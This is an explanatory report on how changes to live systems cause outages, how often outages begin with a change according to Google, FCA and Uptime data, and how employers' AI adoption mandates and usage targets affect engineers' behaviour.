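# Mandates to Adopt AI Agents and Outages Caused by Changes to Live Systems

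## How a change reaches production and how it fails

Companies that run large online services change their code, settings, databases and machines throughout the day. Most of these changes go unnoticed outside the company, but occasionally one takes a service down. AI tools now write a growing share of the changes, and some carry them out on live systems. Many employers want AI to do more of both. An adoption mandate is a requirement, target or tracked measure that an employer uses to press staff to use AI tools.

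Engineers use the word production for the live systems that serve real users, as distinct from the copies on which they test. A change is any alteration to production. New code is the obvious example, but the word also covers a configuration setting, the layout of a database, an extra server or a security patch. Minor-looking changes can do serious harm. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, recall an adjustment to a caching setting that crippled YouTube for 13 minutes, although the engineers had felt pretty sure that nothing bad would follow. (Site reliability engineering is Google's name for the job of keeping large services running.)

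### From a proposal to live users

A code change usually starts on an engineer's own copy of the software. The engineer, perhaps with an AI tool, writes the change and opens a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read before the change joins the shared code. A reviewer comments, asks for corrections and approves the proposal. Automated tests also run on it, often during the review. Unit tests check single components, and integration tests check whether components work together. The engineer then merges the change into the shared code.

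The change then enters a deployment pipeline, a chain of automated stages. In the *Deployment Pipeline Reference Architecture* from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, these stages run from source through build and test to deploy. The build stage turns the source code into a program that servers can run. In an AWS example, that program goes through test environments, waits for a person to approve it, and then enters production in three waves of two regions each. A region is a geographic cluster of data centres. A fault that shows up in the first wave therefore reaches two of the six regions. Many teams also use a canary, a small part of production that receives a change before the rest.

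Monitoring systems then count errors and measure response times, and alert the engineer on call when the numbers look wrong. If the change is to blame, the quickest remedy is often a rollback, which returns the system to its state before the change. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* recommends automating the rollback, and warns against using emergency workarounds to skip steps and against starting one deployment right after another with no time to watch the results. A company can also use a feature flag, a setting that lets it install new code with the feature switched off, turn the feature on for some users, and turn it off again if trouble starts. According to AWS's *Implement change*, turning the feature off requires no rollback.

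More than a decade ago, Amazon measured how long its teams took to get from an idea to a live service. The average was about 16 days, according to AWS's *Going faster with continuous delivery*. Writing the code took a day and a half, and building and deploying it took less than an hour. For almost all the remaining time, the code waited for someone to start a build, run a test or perform a deployment. Amazon's engineers recommended automating these steps, and the proportions have surely shifted since. The figures still show why writing code faster does not by itself mean faster delivery. A tool that wrote the code instantly would have saved a day and a half out of 16 and put more changes into the queue.

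A change can also pass every stage and still fail. AWS re:Post's *It passed every check and still broke production*, part of a series that promotes an AWS product, says this happens because test environments become less like production over time and because tests check the code apart from its surroundings. Walcer and colleagues describe a failure of Google's payments system in March 2022, after engineers deleted a database field. The engineers had already removed every use of the field from the code, but one part of the system received new versions slowly, and the copy running in production still needed the field.

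### Where AI agents join the path

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and edits code over many steps with limited supervision. It normally starts a change by producing a pull request, and a mistake in it has to get past the reviewer, the tests and the staged deployment before it can reach every user. How much these checks protect users depends on whether reviewers actually read what the agent writes.

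An operating agent has permission to act directly on production. It can restart servers, edit live settings or delete a database without going through the pull request and the tests. Unless the company has built separate checks around the agent, a mistake may affect users as soon as the command runs.

Coding agents and operating agents differ more in their permissions than in their models. If an engineer runs a coding agent in a session that holds production passwords, it is also an operating agent, whether or not anyone intended that. Some companies also use agents between writing a change and deploying it. A preview feature of AWS's DevOps Agent, described in the re:Post article, checks a pull request before the merge for signs that it will fail in production. This reviewing agent changes nothing live, so its errors are missed warnings or false alarms.

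### Incidents, triggers and latent defects

An incident is an unplanned disruption or loss of quality in a service, though some companies use the word more narrowly. *Anatomy of an Incident* (Sachto, Walcer and Yang, 2022) explains that Google reserves it for problems that are too big for one person to handle and need an immediate, organised response. An outage is an incident in which the service is unavailable. Engineers also call planned maintenance downtime an outage, but it is not an incident if users know of it in advance. The blast radius of a failure is the number of users, services or regions it can reach.

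The event that starts an outage is its trigger. In Google's podcast episode *Incident Management with Adrienne Walcer*, Walcer, who leads the company's incident management programme, separates the trigger from the hazard that was there before it. She compares the hazard to a gas leak, which can go on for hours in a house until someone flips a light switch. In software the hazard is often a latent defect, a fault that does no harm until some condition exposes it. Google's *Example Postmortem*, a teaching document about an invented outage, lists the hazard and the trigger separately. A search engine for Shakespeare's works fails to release a resource whenever someone searches for a word that Shakespeare never used. Nobody notices, because such searches are rare. Then, although no engineer has just changed anything, someone discovers a new sonnet containing an unknown word, traffic rises 88-fold,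 and the servers collapse.

A change-induced outage is an outage triggered by a change. The usual measure of how often changes go wrong is the change failure rate, the share of deployments that cause a failure in production needing a fix or reversal. It comes from DORA, a research programme now at Google that has studied software teams since 2014. If a team deploys 1,000 times in a month and 50 of those deployments need a rollback or an urgent repair, the rate is 5%. If the team doubles its deployments and the rate stays the same, it will have 100 failures instead of 50. Harvey writes in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics* that small changes are easier to move through the process and to recover from, so the size of changes matters as well as their number.

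DORA also has a deployment rework rate, which counts unplanned deployments made to repair production. Stephens (2025), in *DORA 2025*, expects it to be higher than the failure rate. Neither measure covers failures with outside causes, such as a power cut at a data centre. Harvey (2026) recounts in *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* that DORA narrowed its measure of recovery time in the same way in 2023, because the old version had mixed such failures with those that began with a software change.

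### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Google Cloud, which rents computing to other companies, began rejecting customers' requests in every region of the world. More than seventy of its products had problems, as did Gmail, Google Meet and eight other office products. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that parts of Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many websites, also went down because they relied on Google. That early report attributed the outage to a misconfiguration in Google's identity systems, but Google's full incident report, published on 13 June, gave a different explanation. A customer reprinted Google's report in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

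Service Control, the program that failed, checks each incoming request against policies such as quotas, which limit how much a customer may use. A copy runs in every region and reads policies from a database there. Google replicates those policies around the world almost instantly so that the same quota applies everywhere.

Two weeks earlier, on 29 May, Google added a feature to Service Control for extra quota checks. The new code had no error handling for a policy that contained an empty field, so such a policy would make it follow a null pointer (a reference to nothing) and crash the whole program. Google did not describe how it had reviewed or tested the code, but it promised better testing and better static analysis (automated inspection of source code for faults).

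Google then rolled the code out region by region, which is the standard way to limit the damage a faulty change can do. Nothing went wrong in any region, because no policy yet used the new code. Google had neither tested the code with a policy that used it nor put it behind a feature flag. With a flag, Google wrote, it would have enabled the feature gradually, starting with its own internal projects, and would have caught the fault in staging, the last test environment before production. Hochstein (2025), who writes about software incidents, asks in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* how staging would have revealed a fault that stayed hidden in production for two weeks. The flag would have helped only if somebody had used the feature while it was still confined to a few projects.

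At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database. A validation check that rejected incomplete policies would have stopped it there. In a short notice before the full report, Google (2025) called the change an invalid automated quota update. Google did not explain in either document why the fields were blank, and it did not attribute the code or the policy change to an AI tool.

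The blank fields reached every region within seconds. Google had released the code in stages but sent the data everywhere at once, instead of replicating it gradually with pauses long enough to notice a problem. Hochstein considers data changes "the scariest of them all", ahead of code and configuration changes. Google has since promised to replicate such data in steps, even when the business needs it quickly.

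In each region Service Control read the policy, crashed, restarted and crashed again. Requests failed because the program that had to approve them was down, while the machines customers had already rented kept running. Google had not built Service Control to fail open, which means letting requests through when a check breaks, but now intends to. Failing open does little harm for a quota check, since a few customers might exceed their limits for an hour, but it would be much worse for a check on who may read a file.

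Engineers were investigating within 2 minutes and knew the cause within 10. They also had a safeguard that did work, a "red button" built into the new code for switching off that path. It was ready after about 25 minutes, its rollout was complete within 40, and smaller regions began to recover.

The large us-central1 region, in the middle of the United States, took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover. All its copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the policy database. Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff, a rule that makes each program wait before trying again, for longer after each failure and for a partly random time, so that the attempts spread out. Engineers had to hold back the restarts and send traffic to other databases.

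Customers waited about an hour after the crashes began for Google's first public notice, because the status page depended on the systems that had failed. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, normally steers traffic away from a failing zone, but its *Incident Review* records that all three of its zones were equally affected. GitLab's engineers also had trouble opening Google's control panel. A status page and monitoring that ran independently of Google Cloud would have spared customers some confusion, and Google promised to provide them. Google also froze all changes to Service Control until it could repair the system.

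Google put the length of the outage at three hours, from 10:49 to 13:49. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), an outage-tracking page, lists 7 hours 27 minutes because it counts until 18:18, when the last AI service fully recovered. Both figures are defensible, but anyone comparing outages needs to know when each figure counts the outage as over.

### Why the trigger does not explain the outage

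The policy change triggered the outage on 12 June, but its blank fields would probably have done nothing a month earlier, before the new code was there to read them. The new code did nothing for two weeks until the blank fields arrived, so a team that scored its deployments in the usual way could well have recorded the 29 May release as a success.

Richard Cook, a physician who studied accidents in medicine and other hazardous work, argues in *How Complex Systems Fail* that serious failures need several small faults to combine. Because each fault is necessary and none is sufficient, he writes, no single one is the "root cause". Google's engineers still use the term, and Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* describes a standard template with one entry for the root cause and one for the trigger. But Walcer says in the podcast that a root cause is usually a complex matrix of factors, so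 Google's view is closer to Cook's than its use of the term suggests.

Hochstein also objects that a list of absent safeguards, like the one Google published, implies that careless engineers forgot things and leaves out why their decisions made sense at the time. The engineers had thought about risk carefully enough to build a red button but still didn't use a flag, and nobody outside Google knows why. Cook would add that hindsight makes any fault look more obvious than it was, and that fixes added after an accident tend to make a system more complicated. Hochstein can imagine a future outage in which staged replication leaves regions with different quotas for the same customer. The list explains little about why the outage happened, but it is still useful to engineers because each item identifies a point where the failure could have been stopped.

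A fault outside the company triggered a more recent Google outage. At 06:53 London time on 20 October 2026, an underground cable failed on the utility network near a data centre serving one of the three zones in Google's London region. The batteries held for a few minutes, but the generators never started. Google Cloud (2026) traced this to a latent defect, a misconfigured controller. The building normally had two power feeds, and days earlier workers had opened the breaker on feed B for repairs. The controller measured voltage on the utility's side of that open breaker, so it detected a healthy supply and sent no start signal. The disruption lasted 6 hours 8 minutes and spread to the neighbouring zones as a surge of displaced work reached them. A tally of outages by trigger would count this one as an electrical power failure and omit the maintenance change that had left the building on a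 single feed.

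## How many large outages begin with a change

People who count outages differ in how they record a case like London. Engineers most often say that roughly 70% of outages come from changes, while other published counts range from about 7% to nearly 60%. Much of that spread comes from differences in whose outages the researchers counted and what they recorded about each one.

### Where the 70% figure comes from

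The 70% figure goes back to *Site Reliability Engineering*, a book that Google's engineers published in 2016. In the introduction, Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded the company's site reliability team, wrote that "roughly 70% of outages are due to changes in a live system". He gave no data, time period or definition of an outage. He then recommended gradual releases, quick detection of problems and safe rollbacks, so he seems to have been summarizing experience to support those practices.

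Sloss also used the word "change" loosely. Earlier in the same chapter, available from O'Reilly as *Introduction*, he counted a new type of user traffic among the changes that cause most outages, along with new configurations and new features. By that standard, the rush of searches in Google's fictional Shakespeare outage was a change too.

The book's sequel has better evidence, in an appendix where Google sorted a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017 by trigger. A binary push, meaning the release of a new version of a program, started 37% of the outages, and a configuration push started 31%. Their total of 68% is close enough to Sloss's figure to suggest that both came from the same records, although Google does not connect the two. Sloss's looser definition would also include changes at service providers (5%) and shifts in user behaviour (9%), which would bring the total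 to 82%. Hardware started only 2%.

The tally covers only outages that led to a postmortem. Google's engineers are supposed to write one for every significant incident, so minor faults are mostly missing. The shares of the eight triggers add up to exactly 100%, although Google calls them the top eight. Google may have dropped rarer triggers and rescaled the rest, which would raise every share a little.

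Google also sorted postmortems by root cause, meaning what allowed the trigger to do harm. Faulty software accounts for 41%, failures in the development process for 20%, complex system behaviour for 17%, and poor planning of deployments for only 7%. A reader could therefore conclude that Google blames deployment for 68% of outages, going by triggers, or 7%, going by root causes.

The number has also changed as people repeat it. *Learning from Change* (2026), a study of changes at the Dutch bank ING by Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, gives Google's figure as "roughly 70%" in its introduction and "up to 70%" a little later, which turns an estimate into a maximum. *A site reliability engineer's guide to change management* gives the estimate as 75%. Urs Hölzle, who ran Google's infrastructure, said more cautiously in a Data Center Knowledge interview, *How Google Routes Around Outages*, that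 configuration issues and the rate of change play a significant role in many of the company's outages. He added that a trivial design decision from a year ago may combine with two or three new features and overload a component that used to be reliable. An engineer filling in a postmortem form for such an outage would have to pick one of those features as the trigger or name no trigger.

### Failures during network maintenance

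In *Evolve or Die* (2016), Govindan, Minei and colleagues at Google analysed more than 100 postmortems of high-impact failures over two years. The failures were in the networks inside Google's data centres and the two long-distance networks that link them to each other and to users. During most of the failures, a management operation such as an upgrade was in progress nearby. Four out of five failures lasted between 10 and 100 minutes, far longer than the few minutes a month that Google allows for its most important traffic.

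This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a failure can happen during an upgrade without being caused by it. Google's network is so large that engineers upgrade some part of it almost every day. Govindan and colleagues also point out that an unrelated failure does more damage than usual during an upgrade, and that upgrading a single border router (a machine that connects one network to another) can take more than eight hours. The London building was similarly vulnerable while it ran on one power feed.

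The sample also leaves out repeated failures, because Google's network teams wrote a postmortem only for each new kind of failure. A bad upgrade procedure that failed ten times would appear once, and so would an accident that happened once. The study is a good catalogue of the ways Google's networks break, but it cannot be used to work out what share of outages begin with a change.

*CAPA* (Liu, Scott and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to such a share. It found that management operations caused at least 58% of the outages in Google's data-centre networks since 2018. It also defines an outage more strictly. Google constantly sends test traffic through its networks, and an outage begins when the loss or delay of that traffic passes a set threshold. The operations include software upgrades, added capacity and hardware repairs, so the category is wider than the software and configuration pushes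 in Google's postmortem tally, but the share is ten points lower. Cable and switch failures may explain some of the gap.

### What the public record reveals

All of these figures describe one company. In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) studied 32 popular services, including Gmail, Netflix, WhatsApp and Amazon's cloud. They searched the web for news of outages at each service in every month from 2009 to 2015, and found 1,247 news stories and public postmortems describing 597 unplanned outages. They counted an outage if it affected all or many users and was publicly reported.

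The researchers then labelled each outage with its causes. Upgrades were the most common at 16%, followed by network failures and software bugs at 15% each. Configuration problems made up 10%. The figures for upgrades and configuration add up to 26%, which seems to contradict Google's 70%.

That sum is misleading for two reasons. The percentages are shares of labels, and one outage can have several labels. For example, Microsoft's Azure cloud failed in 2014 during an upgrade in which operators mistakenly changed the configuration of the whole infrastructure and exposed bugs, so the researchers labeled the outage with upgrade, configuration, human error and bugs. More seriously, they could not find a cause for 355 of the 597 outages.

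The published counts include 54 upgrade labels and 34 configuration labels. Seven outages have both, so 81 outages have at least one. That is a third of the 242 outages with a known cause, but 14% of all 597. If every unexplained outage had also begun with an upgrade or a configuration problem, the share would be 73%. The public record is therefore consistent with Google's figure, but also with one a fifth as large.

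The labels also don't correspond exactly to changes. Some of the bugs arrived in new releases, and the researchers did not speculate when a report was vague. Conversely, a software bug can corrupt a configuration that nobody has touched. The count also depends on how openly companies report their outages. One social network averaged 23 outages a year in the data, far more than any other service, mostly because the company announced its own failures.

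### A regulator's review of a million changes

A regulator can demand records that companies don't usually publish. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a report by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, examined more than a million changes that firms made to live systems during 2019. Twenty-three firms (eight wholesale firms, eight retail firms and seven insurers) each supplied 18 measures. Four more firms supplied their complete logs of changes and incidents for the year. The FCA also held workshops and sent a confidential questionnaire to board members.

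According to the review, firms across the industry reported nearly 1,000 material incidents to the FCA in 2019 and attributed 17% of them to changes. Within the sampled firms, changes were a root cause of 7.4% of the incidents that customers noticed, but 24% of those that firms rated as high severity. In an earlier FCA survey, changes accounted for 20% of reported incidents in the year to September 2018, according to The Investment Association (2021), a trade body for investment managers.

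Changes cause few of the many small incidents that customers notice, but their share rises from 7.4% to 24% when only the rarer, severe incidents are counted. The FCA concluded that failed changes can do more harm than other kinds of failure. One likely reason is that a single faulty release can reach every customer at once, while a broken machine often has a spare. The share of outages that begin with a change therefore depends on how severe an outage has to be before it counts. Subbu Allamaraju's *Incidents* weighted incidents by their effect on customers. Change was the most common trigger in his sample and accounted for about a third of the total impact.

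The 17% may also be too low, because it may leave out changes by a firm's suppliers. Suppliers' failures accounted for 18% of the incidents firms reported in 2019, and 22% of those came from changes on the supplier's side. That is roughly another 4% of all incidents, if the FCA counted them separately. Most of the firms in the sample did not track their suppliers' changes.

The FCA also had the number of changes that went well, which Google has never published. Only 1.6% of changes led to an incident. Firms labelled nearly 68,000 changes as major, usually because of high risk or high impact, and 3.8% of those led to an incident. Emergency changes led to incidents no more often than the rest, at 1.5%, even though firms shorten some of the checks on them. The FCA suggested that firms may have handled these changes carefully, or that an incident was often already open when the emergency change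 was made, so nobody opened a second one. All of these rates are approximate. The FCA gave the number of incidents that followed changes as 13,767 in one place and nearly 20,000 in another, and did not explain the difference.

Many firms send major changes to a change advisory board, a committee that must approve them. The boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none in all of 2019. The FCA questioned how much protection this gives, and thought that many boards act like flight controllers, scheduling changes without really checking them. The approval rate alone doesn't show that the boards are ineffective, because engineers who expect questions about rollback plans may prepare better ones and may withdraw weak proposals before the meeting. Many major changes passed the board and then went wrong, but firms send boards their riskiest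 work, so the higher incident rate of major changes doesn't show that the boards fail either.

The FCA found that firms that released smaller changes more often did better than firms with long release cycles. It scored firms on incidents per change, how severe the incidents were, how long they lasted and whether customers noticed, then looked for traits that the best performers shared. Workshop participants agreed that smaller packages of work are more likely to succeed.

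That pattern is a correlation, and frequent releasers differed from the others in many ways. Among firms that deployed at least weekly, 78% had mostly or fully automated deployment and 89% used microservices, which split a system into small parts that engineers can deploy separately. They also had few of the old systems that the FCA linked to more failed changes. A firm with a forty-year-old mainframe might not get the same results just by releasing every day. Firms that made more use of DevOps, which joins development and operations teams and usually speeds up releases, had a slightly higher failure rate, but the FCA declined to draw a conclusion from that because its sample was small.

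Most directors who answered the questionnaire were confident that their firms could make changes without incident, but the average firm in the sample recorded 80 customer-facing incidents from failed changes that year.

### Why data-centre operators blame power

The Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, has published an analysis of outages every year or so since the late 2010s. In the latest, *Annual outage analysis 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) name power as the leading cause of serious outages. In a 2025 survey, 45% of 96 operators blamed power for their most recent serious outage, down from 54% a year earlier. The survey covered failures of the data centres themselves, which helps explain why power ranks so high.

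A second survey, in February and March 2026, had responses from more than 450 operators and covered all outages of computing services, including those that began outside the building. Network trouble was the most common main cause, and power accounted for more than one in five. Neither survey included change in the list of main causes that respondents could choose from. It appeared as an answer when Uptime asked what caused each type of failure. Of 122 respondents who had suffered a major network outage, 41% named failures of configuration or change management. Of 74 who had suffered a major outage of computer systems or software, 51% did so, just behind the 53% who named faults in software or firmware (the software built into hardware). Each respondent could pick up to three causes for the past three years, so these percentages are shares of respondents, not of outages.

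An outage that began with a change can also be counted as a power failure, as the one in London was, and Donnellan and colleagues note that operators usually record such cases that way. Uptime rates the accuracy of outage data from public reports as "poor" and that of its surveys as only fair to good.

These numbers differ from Google's partly because the companies are different. Google builds its services to survive the loss of a machine, which may be why so few of its outages start with hardware, and its engineers record the trigger separately from the cause. Banks record a root cause on their incident forms, and they rely more on old systems and outside suppliers. For a company that runs large software services and releases new versions constantly, a reasonable estimate is that about two-thirds of large outages begin with a change. That estimate may not apply to a bank or a data-centre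 operator, which would need to check its own records.

### A large share of outages, a small risk per change

Even where it is right, the two-thirds figure gives only the share of outages that began with a change. Someone about to deploy a change needs to know the chance that it will start an outage, which also depends on how many changes the company makes. Suppose a company has ten outages a year and changes trigger seven of them. If it makes 100,000 changes a year, the risk per change is 7 in 100,000. If it makes only 100, the risk is 7%. A cause can account for most outages simply because it is so common (the base-rate problem), so the two-thirds figure does not show that changes are dangerous.

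Liu and colleagues report that staff repair hardware in an average Google data-centre network every 35 minutes, or about 15,000 times a year. Nearly all of these repairs must be harmless, or the networks would hardly ever work. The yearly rate of incidents fell by more than 73% after Google began to route management operations through a system that limits their pace and checks the network's health. Repairs continued during this time.

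Kapel and colleagues examined the bank ING's records of 175,000 changes completed between November 2022 and October 2023. They found that about 4,000 of them, or 2.4%, were linked to an incident in the top two of the bank's five priority levels. This is higher than the FCA's 1.6%, even though it counts only ING's more serious incidents, but the two rates are not really comparable because one bank may put into a single change what another would split into five. The links also depend on engineers filling in the right field of a form after an incident, and Kapel and colleagues acknowledge that they do this less reliably when hurrying to restore service.

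A statistical model trained on a bank's past changes was better than the bank's existing rules at predicting which changes would cause trouble. The predictions were meant to help engineers decide which changes to examine more closely. The most useful clues included the wording of the change description and facts about the team responsible, and adding each team's track record helped modestly.

Such predictions are hard to use because harmful changes are rare. A hypothetical check that catches 80% of the harmful changes at a bank like ING and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones would flag about 3,400 harmful changes and 17,000 harmless ones in a year. Five out of six warnings would be false alarms, so engineers may well stop reading them. The same arithmetic applies to any reviewer, human or AI, looking for a few bad changes among many good ones.

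Stopping changes would not remove the risk either. Firms need changes to fix security holes, replace failing parts and add capacity before demand outgrows it. Govindan and colleagues conclude that a network becomes more robust if engineers keep changing it in small steps with the right safeguards, a result they call counter-intuitive.

### The large cloud outages of 2025

Many of the best-known outages of 2025 broadly fit Google's pattern. The table classifies them by trigger, using Google's incident report, Donnellan and colleagues, and Cockroach Labs' *2025 top outages*. The last is a database company's blog post and the weakest of the three sources.

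| Outage | What set it off | Was it a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June | An automated policy update with blank fields | Yes, to data |
| AWS, October | Routine automation that wrote wrong address records | No new release |
| Microsoft Azure, October | A configuration error | Yes, to configuration |
| Cloudflare, November | A configuration error in the system that manages bots | Yes, to configuration |
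| Cloudflare, December | A faulty protective step in its web firewall | Yes, to a security control |

The date of the Azure outage is uncertain in these sources. Cockroach Labs gives 29 October, while Donnellan and colleagues list a global Azure outage in the third quarter, which is probably the same event under the wrong heading. "Configuration error" is also a loose label, because it doesn't specify when the setting became wrong, and a bad setting can go months without causing a problem. Cockroach Labs discusses the Azure and December Cloudflare outages as examples of poor change management, which supports counting them as changes.

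Large outages look different at cloud companies than at other companies. Donnellan and colleagues list ten major outages of 2025 across all industries. Ransomware, in which attackers lock a company's systems and demand payment, caused three of them, at Marks & Spencer, Jaguar and the technology distributor Ingram Micro. A suspected electrical fault started a fire at a telephone exchange in Cairo, and a mainframe software failure stopped payments at Barclays for reasons not given in the list. Only the Azure and Cloudflare outages plainly began with changes to software or settings. Two more happened during work on equipment: a battery caught fire as workers removed it from a government computing site in South Korea, and a mistake during maintenance of a cooling system halted trading at the exchange operator CME. Counting these two as changes brings the total to four of the ten, or five if AWS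 is also counted.

The AWS case is hard to classify because nobody had just released anything. The failure began with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which turns a name into a machine's network address. An automated system at Amazon keeps those address records up to date as machines come and go. According to Donnellan and colleagues, a defect in that system spread incorrect records, which caused other services to fail and disrupted thousands of businesses, many of them for several hours.

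Amazon traced the defect to a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes act in a particular order. Two copies of the record-keeping program were running at once, and together they left the database's address in Amazon's Northern Virginia region blank. The automation could not repair the blank record, so engineers restored it by hand.

The race condition was a latent defect, like the missing error handling at Google, and an ordinary run of the automation exposed it. An investigator would have found no recent release to roll back, but a program had altered a live record, which is a change in the broad sense. The event also does not clearly fit any trigger on Google's list, unless "configuration push" covers settings that software pushes to itself. Outages caused by operating agents will be hard to classify for the same reason, since a company may never log the agents' actions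 as releases.

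## Adoption mandates and what they reward

If about two-thirds of large outages at software companies begin with a change, anything that leads engineers to make more changes, or to check them less carefully, could cause more outages. Since 2025, many employers have pushed their engineers to write those changes with AI tools. Employers have already softened some of these mandates, often because the tools cost more than expected.

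### What employers ask for

The best-known usage target is Amazon's. In early 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing Amazon employees rather than a published policy, that the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was closely tracking adoption. Amazon had already steered engineers towards Kiro, its own coding agent. *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (Reuters, 2025) quotes an internal memo in which the company said it did not plan to support additional AI development tools from other firms. Developers complained, and Amazon later let them use rivals such as Claude Code and Codex, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*.

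The 80% target seems to have lasted at least until the summer of 2026, when The Decoder still reported it. In October, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) announced a revised guideline that puts the outcome of an engineer's work above the choice of tools. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026), Amazon still considers token use, adoption and code activity useful signals, but warns that turning them into targets may add cost or complexity. (Tokens are the small units of text that AI models process and providers charge for.) It is unclear whether the 80% target still applies.

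Other employers count AI use in performance reviews. Meta told its staff in 2025 to document their "AI-driven impact", and the policy was fully active by February 2026, according to *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (Abdullahi, 2026). Meta has since issued new guidance for its reviews. An internet company in Shenzhen expects programmers to generate more than 80% of their code with AI and counts any shortfall against their quarterly ratings, according to Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (June 2026). The payroll company Remote adopted a milder requirement, which is harder to inflate than a count of prompts. By November 2026 it had made a five-hour AI course compulsory, with a poor mark in the performance review for anyone who skipped it, according to *$3 billion Remote CEO told every employee to take a five-hour AI course* (Royle, 2026).

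Shopify, which makes software for online shops, introduced a different rule in April 2025. Its chief executive told teams to show that AI could not do a job before they asked to hire someone for it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that the chief executive also called effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase went further and dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Shopify's rule applies to hiring and has no direct effect on production, although a team that cannot hire another reviewer may have to rely on AI to review its code. More than a year and a half later, it is unclear how strictly Shopify still applies the rule.

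Employees often started usage leaderboards themselves. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a Meta employee had built one called "Claudeonomics", which showed the top 250 token users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". It came down after the press wrote about it. Amazon's KiroRank closed on 29 May (Fortune, 2026). Amazon says employees created it as a beta project, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*. Neither leaderboard was a management order, but staff did not always treat them as optional. Although Amazon had told employees that token counts would not affect their reviews, several still worried that managers were watching, according to Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*.

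The last kind of mandate requires more output. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026) summarises an internal document that Business Insider obtained in April 2026. Amazon's retail division wanted 80% of those teams to adopt "AI-native" practices, and about 60% had done so by February. It also expected at least 25 teams to raise their output tenfold within the year. Most teams were to triple their software release speed, and top executives were following their progress, according to People Matters. A study by He and colleagues covers a smaller software company whose chief technology officer emailed the engineers in June 2025 with a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

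### How staff meet a target

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows in unusual detail how people meet a usage target, because the researchers could read every query that employees submitted. They studied a medical-device company in China that opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 sales, research, support and office staff in March 2025. After a month, only 14.8% had tried it. The company then required everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned employees the first time they missed the target and fined them about 2% of average monthly pay if they missed it repeatedly. By the end of June, 59.1% of staff had used the assistant, so about two in five had still never tried it despite the fines.

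Employees who did use it mostly stopped at the threshold. In a typical month, 12% of them submitted exactly 200 queries, and 95% submitted no more than 220. Activity more than doubled in the last few working days of the month. Queries that repeated one the same person had already sent that month, or that had nothing to do with work, made up 31% of the total.

Staff complained about the time this took, and in July 2025 head office lowered the target to 100. Some branches told their employees at once, some waited, and 15 kept enforcing the old target until the end of the year, so Gong and colleagues could compare staff under both targets in the same month. The lower target cut the number of queries by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the reduction. Salespeople's monthly sales rose by 7%, but that figure comes from only eight branches and is less certain than the query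 counts. These employees did not change production systems, but the study shows that much of a measured rise in AI use can be unproductive queries when the employer punishes low use.

The evidence from technology companies is thinner. Some Amazon employees told 404 Media that they had cheated to climb KiroRank, including one whose managers had said the employee wasn't using AI enough. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, described developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce who deliberately wasted tokens to satisfy usage measures. None of these accounts includes a rate for such behavior, and Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, call such reports anecdotal.

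Agarwal and colleagues also show why employers would struggle to detect padding from the bills. They followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, for five weeks and compared each engineer's token spending with their commits (saved sets of code edits). In weeks when an engineer spent twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, the 90th percentile of spending was 39 to 240 times the 10th. Some of that gap must come from real work, since staff also used agents for research, analysis and planning, which may never produce a commit. A manager who sees only the token count cannot distinguish that work from an agent repeating steps without making progress.

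He et al. looked for gaming at the company that had ordered a doubling of pull requests, and found little. Engineers could have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the pull requests got larger. The extra ones were more often features and bug fixes than routine maintenance, and longer working time explained at most a fifth of the increase. The difference from the Chinese company makes sense, because nobody has to accept a fake query, whereas a colleague or an automated reviewer normally looks at a pull request before it is merged. The software company also set one target for the whole organisation, while the Chinese company fined individuals.

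### Why employers don't leave it to choice

One reasonable argument for mandates is that learning to use AI tools takes time now and the benefits come later, so busy engineers put it off. Gil Luria, a technology analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, said most people will not try something new without an incentive. The jump in first use at the Chinese company supports this, although the mandate covered everyone at once, so there was no comparison group. He et al. found that an engineer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with use, while light users gained nothing.

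However, the learning argument is a better reason to give developers time and training than to set an output target. *Maybe We Need Some More Examples* (Miller, Choudhuri et al., 2025) describes a "productivity pressure paradox", in which developers who must keep up their output while learning a new tool go back to familiar methods because learning requires a temporary dip in output. An employer that wants people to learn would have to lower its expectations for a while, but an order to triple releases raises them.

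Competition is another reason for these mandates. *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* (Conaway, 2026), a DORA article, reports that some technology leaders see token leaderboards as a way to force a change of mindset that they believe their company needs to survive. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, has said that his best engineer spends the equivalent of his salary on tokens and is five to ten times more productive. This claim is about one engineer and comes from an executive whose company has invested heavily in AI. Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, and in its memo it asked engineers for feedback to improve the product.

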